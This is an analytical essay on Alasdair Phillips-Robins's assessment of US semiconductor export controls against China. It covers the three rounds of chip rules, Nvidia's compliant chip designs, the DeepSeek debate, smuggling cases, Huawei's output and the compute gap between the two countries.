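# Alasdair Phillips-Robins on US semiconductor export controls against China

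## Phillips-Robins and the controls he assesses

Alasdair Phillips-Robins is a policy analyst who writes about US export controls on semiconductors. US export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without government permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence and the machines that make them. Phillips-Robins worked on the policy in government and then assessed it from outside. His main claim is that the total computing power each country holds matters more than how advanced any one exported chip is.

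He came to the subject as a lawyer and editor. *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*, his staff page at the Carnegie Endowment, the Washington think tank where he later worked, lists a history degree from Cambridge, a law degree from Yale, a clerkship with a federal appeals judge and a job as an associate editor at *Foreign Affairs*. From 2023 to 2025 he was a senior policy advisor to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, and covered AI, semiconductors and export controls. The Commerce Department writes and enforces the chip rules through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Phillips-Robins arrived after the first rules of October 2022, in the year of the second round, and was still there for the third in December 2024. The Carnegie page does not credit him with writing any of them, but he is judging the work of his own former office, which is a reason to check his account against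 other people's.

He then became a fellow at Carnegie, a post he still held in April 2026 but has since left. The staff page lists no new position. He has written a few short essays on chip controls, three of which matter most here. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), written with Winter-Levy, is about chip sales to the rest of the world. He wrote *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) alone. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), written with Noah Tan, a junior fellow at Carnegie, is the fullest statement of his position. These essays are policy arguments, and most of the numbers in them are other people's estimates.

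### What AI chips do and why buyers need so many

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. To train a model, developers run data through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. Running the finished model for customers takes the same kind of arithmetic for every word it produces.

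Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sells a chip called the H100 that can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that practical rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 years on a single H100 and about a month on 100,000 of them.

Buyers of AI chips pay for fast links and fast memory as well as arithmetic speed. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, and the chips must constantly exchange results over the links. When the model is generating answers, the bottleneck is often how quickly each chip can read the weights from its memory. Nvidia has repeatedly lowered one specification to satisfy the US rules while leaving the others high.

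Developers' demand for computing power has grown quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the growth for the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018, or a doubling about every six months. Phillips-Robins points out that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running the models it released. He adds that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips lead to better products, and the revenue from those products pays for more research. That last step is plausible, but he doesn't measure it.

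The word for computing power in this debate is "compute". For a country, Phillips-Robins and Tan define it as the stock of AI chips weighted by how effective each one is. If a country has *n*₁ chips of performance *p*₁, *n*₂ chips of performance *p*₂ and so on, then

*C* = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + …

and the compute ratio is *C* for the United States divided by *C* for China. They estimated it in April 2026 at somewhere between 9 and 12 to 1. The formula treats chips as interchangeable: seven weak ones count the same as one that is seven times stronger. Real clusters are less forgiving, since more chips means more electricity and more time lost passing results between them. But the formula does capture why a limit on the quality of each chip cannot by itself limit a country's total.

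### Licenses, and the machines that make chips

Most of the controls require an export license, which is the Commerce Department's permission for a controlled sale. The departments of State, Energy and Defense also have a say in licensing. The government can refuse a license, or grant one that limits how many chips the seller may ship, sets an expiry date and imposes other conditions. Phillips-Robins notes that officials can also revoke a license "with the stroke of a pen". Much of his later argument depends on the license requirement, because keeping it lets Washington allow a kind of chip and still decide how many China gets.

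Chipmaking equipment falls under separate rules because a ban on chip sales stops China from buying foreign chips but not from making its own. To make them, Chinese factories need machines that only a few companies in the world can build, above all the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. Each machine produces chips for years. Chris McGuire (2025), a former State Department official who favors strict controls, told Congress that equipment controls are "the single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China.

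Phillips-Robins also treats equipment as a choke point. He singles out deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which Washington and its allies have kept from some Chinese companies but not all. The Dutch company ASML makes them, so the United States needs help from the Netherlands to close this gap. Chip controls are easier to change because Washington has direct authority over Nvidia.

### Three rounds of controls

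BIS issued the first rules on October 7, 2022. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes them as covering advanced AI chips, some computer systems containing such chips, and equipment for making advanced chips. Before these rules, Washington had mostly restricted particular Chinese companies and military users, and any other Chinese firm could buy the best AI chips on the market. The chips affected by the new rules made up only about one percent of the world market by sales, according to a specialist interviewed by The Wire China.

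Under the chip rule, a chip needed a license only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could perform per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. The second was a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both.

Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The A800 and H800, which it made for China, had the same arithmetic speed as the originals but links of only 400 gigabytes per second, and so needed no license. Nvidia's published specifications show what it gave up each time:

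| Chip | Arithmetic score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | License needed for China from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a test of performance density, the arithmetic score divided by the area of the chip, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many small chips that each scored below 4,800. The same round extended license requirements to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy explain that this was partly because officials worried that chips sold there would end up in China. Chinese companies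 had been able to buy A800s and H800s lawfully for a year by then, and they did not have to give up the chips they had bought.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the October 2023 rule began to apply to chips of its density. The rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. This combination made the H20 a poor chip for training but a good one for running models. Raimondo said in December 2023 that her department was looking at "every spec of every new chip", but the H20 stayed legal for the rest of Biden's term.

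The round of December 2, 2024 mainly targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese designers had been able to buy this memory abroad and combine it with their own processors. The round also covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies and other organizations to the list of those that need a license to receive American technology. These additions were meant to stop Chinese chipmakers from continuing to use less restricted affiliates and foreign-built tools to get around the earlier rules.

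The memory rule did not stop sales of the H20, because it exempted memory already built into a finished processor. Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts that the Trump administration restricted the chip four months later, in April 2025, which led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion write-off, and then reversed the decision in July.

### The diffusion rule and what followed

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, divided countries into close allies that could buy advanced chips almost freely, arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia that could not buy them, and a large middle group. Each country in the middle group could receive chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. More were available through agreements between governments or to data-center companies that met strict security standards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025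 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. BIS completed the formal repeal only in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Phillips-Robins was at Commerce when the department published the diffusion rule. He and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the rule's country groups, but they listed several mistakes in it. The group of favored allies left out Poland, Israel and Switzerland, among others. A company in a middle-group country could also buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, which they thought would let smugglers set up shell companies and stockpile chips. They suggested a limit of around 300.

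The November 2026 rule that repealed it also closed a gap that predated the chip controls. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data center even if it could not lawfully import them. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will supply more than 12 million points of combined arithmetic score, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent. The threshold applies to the total a customer gets, which is much closer to what Phillips-Robins cares about than a limit on each chip.

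Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to Latin America. Brazil's inclusion fits that warning, although the Commerce Department cited a higher risk of diversion there rather than proven diversion.

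### From a lead of two generations to the largest lead possible

Phillips-Robins and Tan attribute all these rules to one change of aim. Before 2022, they write, Washington generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, a policy known as relative advantage. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers in 2018, it withheld only a limited set of the newest machines and singled out particular companies as security threats. China could keep buying, and what it could buy improved as American technology advanced.

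Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, ended that policy in a speech in September 2022, a few weeks before the first round of controls. He said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Phillips-Robins is not alone in holding that the doctrine changed. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* also starts its account of the Biden controls from Sullivan's speech. *Back to the Future*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes October 2022 as a paradigm shift from a "sliding scale" to "freeze-in-place".

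The arithmetic threshold, a score of 4,800, roughly matched Nvidia's best chip in 2020. By 2024 Nvidia had announced the B200, which scores about 36,000. A fixed ceiling therefore widens the gap every year without any new rule, whereas under relative advantage the ceiling would have risen too.

Still, the Biden administration did less than Sullivan's phrase suggests. The H20 chip was designed after the second round of controls, and the administration left it legal to sell to China until the end of Biden's term. Many Chinese factories could also keep buying immersion lithography machines. Phillips-Robins and Tan are right about the direction of the change in policy, but they describe a sharper change than the sales record supports.

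Phillips-Robins and Tan also use "relative advantage" in their own sense, and would set the US lead in terms of total compute rather than chip generations. The second Trump administration has returned to something like the old policy by approving chips that are some distance behind Nvidia's newest, including the H200 since December 2025. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that a lead in chip generations is a poor measure of the balance between the two countries if China can buy millions of older chips.

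That leaves Washington with three broad options. The strictest, and the closest to McGuire's view, is to deny China as much compute as possible by withholding both chips and the equipment to make them. The second, which the Trump administration prefers, is to sell China chips so that Nvidia keeps its Chinese customers and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, does not get their business. In the third, Phillips-Robins and Tan take the decision to sell as given and would allow sales only up to a limit set by the compute ratio.

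## Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Phillips-Robins offers two main pieces of evidence that the controls are having an effect: the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and Chinese developers say they cannot get enough chips. Both are good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that the shortage has held back Chinese AI, because by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

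### The compute gap

The ratio of between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 that Phillips-Robins and Tan gave in April 2026 depends on other estimates. Analysts have to estimate China's stock of chips from legal imports, factory output, the smuggling rate and how long chips last. They disagree about several of these, and published figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. That is only about three to one, but the American chips are more powerful on average. The count would match Phillips-Robins's ten to one if the average American chip were a little over three times as powerful as the average Chinese one. This seems plausible, since an H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as an H20.

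Phillips-Robins writes that Chinese developers consistently name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. The best-known example is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI lab DeepSeek. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen quotes Liang as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also estimated that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

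Chip orders are stronger evidence of a shortage than companies' complaints, since a company may complain to get more chips or to excuse being behind. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April 2026, so they would probably own far more Nvidia chips if the US government let them.

Phillips-Robins thinks a lead in chips grows over time through research, products and revenue. The research part of this argument is the easiest to defend. Developers test an idea by training models with it, and most ideas fail, so a lab with more chips can try more of them. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim compare this to a chemist trying many mixtures before settling on a formula.

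AI companies also need chips to serve their users. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users when its app became popular in early 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it ran out of computing capacity.

The revenue step fits China less well. DeepSeek belongs to a rich hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang says he has the money. The controls take away his ability to spend it on chips.

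### The DeepSeek debate

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025. A week later its app was the most downloaded in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. Investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained V3 for about $5.6 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows where the figure comes from. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, the slower-linked version of the H100. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

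2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek said this figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out the cost of building a lab. SemiAnalysis, a chip consulting firm, estimated from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 60,000 Nvidia chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If the chip estimate is right, V3's training run used about one in thirty of their chips.

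SemiAnalysis also believes that 10,000 of the chips were H100s, which Nvidia could never lawfully sell to China. The V3 claim may still be true. Much of V3's engineering works around slow links between chips, which would have been a strange use of effort if DeepSeek had trained it on H100s.

John Villasenor argued against the controls in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), nine days after R1 came out. He said they may be speeding up Chinese AI because they force Chinese engineers to use chips efficiently. The engineers then find methods that American companies miss, since companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to be efficient. He added that China will eventually make its own advanced chips and will then have both the chips and the better methods.

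Lin and Heim at RAND replied a week later that DeepSeek's savings were roughly what should have been expected. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months over the previous twelve years. Allen made the same point in March 2025 and added that High-Flyer, which did high-frequency trading, had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed.

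Both replies also stress timing. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that those controls did not cover. According to Allen, US officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia could turn an A100 into a lawful A800 by blowing fuses on the finished chip to slow its links. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023. On this account, DeepSeek showed what a Chinese lab could do under a badly drafted rule.

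Lin and Heim argue that if scarcity drove innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field. This is their weakest argument, because Villasenor's case requires only that scarcity push a rich and talented lab toward efficiency, and Allen concedes that it did. A better objection is that DeepSeek published its methods. American labs could apply them to many more chips, so they also benefited from whatever China gained through scarcity.

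Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) still makes a version of Villasenor's argument, though it accepts that the controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power.

Phillips-Robins has published very little on DeepSeek. In one sentence of their essay, he and Tan suggest that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the October 2023 update. They use this to show how long a mistake in chip policy lasts. Their point amounts to Villasenor's argument about timing, though they don't mention him. A ban stops new purchases, but the chips already in China keep working for years, so the controls act with a lag.

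A lag can explain away any Chinese success unless it has a time limit, and this one does. The Council on Foreign Relations says the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.2 a year. If that continues, chips that could handle a leading training run in October 2023 could supply only about one seventy-fourth of the computing power for one in October 2026. So while old chips help to explain R1, they can't explain much about the Chinese models of late 2026.

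### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have had three other ways to get computing power despite the controls, and the simplest was to buy hardware before it was banned. Nvidia's sales to China came to more than $9 billion in the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, although not all of that was for AI chips. News of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory came out in July 2024, but the ban did not come until December, and Lin and Heim think that Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. These purchases were legal, so better enforcement would not have stopped them, but faster rules might have.

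Smuggling grew once the legal chips got worse. Allen reports almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s, but says large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. That summer, journalists at The Information, a technology news site, interviewed people in eight smuggling networks. People in each network gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

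The largest known case involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They allegedly used fake equipment to fool an American inspector (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), so the total is still only the prosecutors' figure.

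SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek works out at roughly $30,000 a chip, including servers. At that price, $2.5 billion buys around 80,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer and more expensive. That is less than 2 percent of the 4.6 million chips that CSIS projected for China, so this scheme barely changes the national ratio. But 80,000 chips would be a very large number for a single lab, since the biggest models take tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips to train. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes a separate case worth more than $300 million, and nobody knows how many smugglers have not been caught.

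Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that smuggling would move to new countries, as it had when it appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia. They named India as another place it could go next and compared restricting one country at a time to whack-a-mole. This risk was one of their reasons for wanting to keep the diffusion rule's country groups.

The sequence fits their argument but doesn't prove that the controls caused the move. Smugglers also go where there are data centers and little inspection. Even if the smuggling moved, finding new routes and buyers takes time and money, so the controls may have reduced smuggling overall.

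Renting is harder to measure because a count of the chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies have reportedly used in Malaysia and other nearby countries. Chinese developers have therefore had more computing power than the ten-to-one ratio implies, though it is unclear how much more. The November 2026 rule on rentals came too late to affect any Chinese model released so far. Data centers that already had large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

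### How far behind Chinese models are

Most comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. China's leading labs publish the weights of many of their best models and the leading American labs usually don't, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's gap by how much earlier a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined set of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 at its release.

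Other tests show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months since January 2026, but at six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in the UK government's cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on tests they have seen, so the three-month estimate probably understates the Chinese models' lag.

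Still, this evidence doesn't suggest that the American lead is compounding. Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but the British cybersecurity figures moved the other way. If a ten-to-one advantage in compute produced a compounding lead, the gap should be growing more clearly by now.

Efficiency explains part of the small gap, because it is cheaper to reach a level that someone else has already reached. But it doesn't explain all of it. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to wait about 27 months to match it:

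8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27

The best Chinese labs are much closer to their American rivals than the two countries' chip totals suggest, partly because no lab trains a model with a whole country's chips. Several rival companies share the American total, and they use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese lab can stay close if it has enough chips for its own research and training, even if the rest of the country has few. For this reason, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one place matters more than its national total.

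This is a serious problem for Phillips-Robins's measure, at least as a guide to who has the best model. It weakens his broader case less, because he also wants compute for serving customers. Heim predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its lead in total compute, and he thought that lead would matter most for the economy.

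Chinese labs may also have benefited from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Allen considers the evidence that DeepSeek did this quite strong, because its early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. The models could also have learned to do so from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

American companies have since made their models harder to copy. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese labs can progress without copying, because Moonshot released it after those changes. But Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before the changes, so the release date is weak evidence that it didn't copy. Moonshot denies that its previous model, K3, was a copy.

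The gap between publicly released models may also be smaller than the real gap. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An American lab that waits six months to release its best model would look six months less advanced than it is.

None of this shows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Allen thinks that without them China might already be ahead of the United States, while Villasenor's argument implies that Chinese labs would have been less inventive. Comparing Chinese AI before and after October 2022 can't settle the question, because ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the first controls and set off a worldwide rush to buy chips. The controls also affected American AI, because Nvidia could sell every AI chip it made, so many of the chips that China could not buy went to American companies instead.

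## Effects on Huawei, American chip firms and allies

The most serious argument against the controls is that they fund Huawei's growth. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei spends the money developing better ones. Nvidia and the American equipment makers also lose sales that would have paid for their own research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that this loss of market share could make American chip firms less competitive over time.

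Recent sales figures fit the argument. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that US policy had "already largely backfired". Tom's Hardware, the technology news site that reported his remark, said Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year. That is roughly equal to Nvidia's total revenue from China in the year it could sell the A800 and H800 there.

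As Phillips-Robins describes it, the Trump administration's case for selling chips to China is that Nvidia would draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers, depriving them of revenue and feedback. Feedback matters because a new AI chip becomes easier to use as developers training models on it run into faults in its software and the chipmaker fixes them. Most developers already write for Nvidia's software, and each one who switches to Huawei's helps Huawei improve it.

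Phillips-Robins thinks Beijing will not let this plan work. China's effort to replace foreign technology began long before the chip controls, he writes, and the government has signaled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products. Foreign chips would only supply what Chinese companies can't produce. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, similarly argues that Beijing wants both American chips and its own chip industry.

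What has happened with the H200 so far supports him. Chinese companies placed large orders, but Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who favors strict controls, told the Senate in June that none had arrived as of April. He suggests that some officials in Beijing want to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei. He also says that they may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or that the labs may already get better chips by smuggling and renting. Strict American licensing rules may also be partly responsible, but Washington had agreed to sell the chips and Huawei still had not lost its customers.

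The plan is also flawed because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so most Nvidia chips sold in China would go to buyers who would otherwise have had to wait. Nvidia would have to fill that shortage, probably with millions of chips, before it took much revenue from Huawei. Smaller sales could still hurt Huawei somewhat by lowering prices and keeping developers on Nvidia's software.

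### Huawei's chips and how many it makes

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which consists of two older 910B processors in one package. Phillips-Robins writes that the H200 is "some 30 percent more powerful". Measured the other way, the 910C has about 23 percent less processing power than the H200:

1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, Chris McGuire says there is good reason to think the 910C does quite a bit worse in practice than on paper.

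The number of chips Huawei can make is less certain. The Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while other estimates were around 800,000. McGuire sides with the department, partly because of a press report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 chips in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025.

Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that, adjusted for performance, US firms would make at least twenty times as many chips as Chinese producers in 2025 and at least fifty times as many in 2026. The 2025 estimate holds even if Huawei made 800,000 chips. McGuire says Nvidia would make about 5 million chips that year, each five to six times as powerful as Huawei's. Adjusted for performance, that is 31 to 38 times Huawei's output if Huawei made 800,000 chips, and 125 to 150 times if it made 200,000. These ratios are somewhat too high because not all of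 Nvidia's chips are its best model.

Feith cites estimates for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which puts US production at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. On those figures, US production would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's, so "at least fifty" is about right, though the low end of the range is below fifty.

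Production ratios are much higher than the ten-to-one ratio in installed compute because China's stock includes many foreign chips. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips alone made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025. China would therefore fall much further behind if it had to rely on its own chips.

Huawei began selling the Ascend 950PR, the first chip in its next series, in early 2026, roughly on schedule. Feith says the chip still lags Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. It is especially weak in memory speed, which Tom's Hardware reports as up to 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the H100's 3.35. Huawei scheduled a second version, the 950DT, for the fourth quarter of 2026, and its memory should reach 4 terabytes a second, the same as the H20's.

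The next model, the Ascend 960, is due in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). This fits Phillips-Robins's statement that Huawei does not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. By then the H200 will be more than three years old. McGuire calculates from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans that Nvidia's best chip in late 2027 will be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Feith uses a lower forecast of 17 times. Both figures assume that the companies deliver what they have announced.

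Huawei's plans for volume are more ambitious. It aimed to raise output in 2026 to as many as 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per chip, as in the 910C, that would be enough for up to 800,000 chips. But the target includes dies that Huawei already had in stock. McGuire says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made many of the 910B dies and Huawei obtained them illegally, though he does not know the number. So some of Huawei's output doesn't show what Chinese factories can make.

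### Lithography and memory

Chip factories print circuits by shining light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer details. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML makes them. US officials have worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep them out of China. Chinese factories use deep ultraviolet immersion machines instead, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. One exposure with these machines is too coarse for the finest layers of a modern chip, so the factory has to split the pattern into several exposures and line them up almost perfectly.

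Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. McGuire considers 30 percent a generous guess for the yield of Huawei's chips and thinks 10 percent is possible. He also thinks SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is probably stuck at the 7-nanometer generation, while Nvidia's chips keep improving as TSMC moves to finer generations.

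SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Chinese production. It forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which it thought was enough for Huawei to make millions of dies using only part of SMIC's capacity. Huawei could grow that quickly and still remain far behind Nvidia. A rate of 80,000 wafers a month is 960,000 a year, and McGuire estimates that China would need about 11 million to match Nvidia's output of computing power in 2027, even with his generous guesses about yield.

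The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI explains that this memory's short connections and thousands of data paths carry far more data than ordinary memory on a circuit board. A factory with plenty of processor dies but too little of this memory can't turn the dies into finished AI chips.

SemiAnalysis considered memory the tighter of the two limits. In 2025 it projected that CXMT, the main Chinese producer, would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei's target of 600,000 chips would then depend on stockpiled foreign memory or its own new memory. Huawei says it developed the memory in the 950 series itself but has not said how it makes that memory. If SemiAnalysis is right, the memory rule limited Huawei more in 2026 than the lithography rules did, although Washington introduced it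 more than two years after the first controls.

### Whether the controls sped up indigenization

Phillips-Robins is right that China's push to make its own chips began before the US export controls. Beijing was already spending heavily on chips under its National Integrated Circuit plan and Made in China 2025, an industrial program from 2015. McGuire points out that in 2019, when Nvidia could still sell its best chips in China, Huawei had an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it.

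China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, but CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls sped it up. It cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that Chinese companies would supply half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. American Affairs, a policy journal, gives the best explanation of how the controls could have had this effect. Chinese chip factories had been reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools while they could buy better foreign ones. Besides government subsidies, Chinese toolmakers needed customers willing to test their machines on real production lines, and the controls gave them those customers. Phillips-Robins's point that the drive began earlier does not rebut this explanation.

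In September 2026 TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* described Morgan Stanley data that seemed to strengthen the case that the controls had backfired. The data covered 229 companies that had listed since 2022 on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology firms. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on technologies where China depends on foreigners, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 had close ties to the chip supply chain.

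The data don't fully support the headline, because a company that raises money to build a lithography part has not yet built one. They also provide some evidence for Phillips-Robins. Morgan Stanley judged that 41 percent of the companies that listed in 2022 already contributed to China's self-sufficiency drive, and most of them must have started preparing before the first controls in October. The share rose to about 60 percent in 2026. So the trend began before the controls, though they may well have added to it.

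Analysts who follow Chinese factories report slow progress on advanced chips. Electronics360, an engineering news site, quotes Joanne Chiang of TrendForce, who expects "steady, incremental optimization" over five years. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who concede that tighter controls could partly constrain advanced computing while speeding up the move to domestic chips.

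Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as a single policy. Limits on chip sales give Huawei customers, while limits on equipment and memory restrict how many chips it can make for them. The chip limits alone would probably have backfired somewhat. Huawei earns more money because of them, but the equipment limits make it hard to turn that money into better chips. It might eventually succeed by paying for the development of Chinese tools to replace the foreign ones.

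The balance of compute depends heavily on how soon that happens. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that, under strict and well-enforced controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but only five times as much if it grows quickly.

### What American companies lost

Phillips-Robins does not estimate the cost to American firms in his essay on the H200 decision. The clearest figures are in Nvidia's quarterly results, which included a $4.5 billion charge for the April 2025 restriction on the H20. Nvidia had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

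These losses are real, but they overstate the total cost of the controls. Nvidia had few buyers outside China for the H20s it had already made. With notice, it could have used the same manufacturing capacity to make chips that American companies were waiting to buy. The longer-term cost will come if demand elsewhere slows after Chinese customers have settled on Huawei, and nobody can measure that cost yet.

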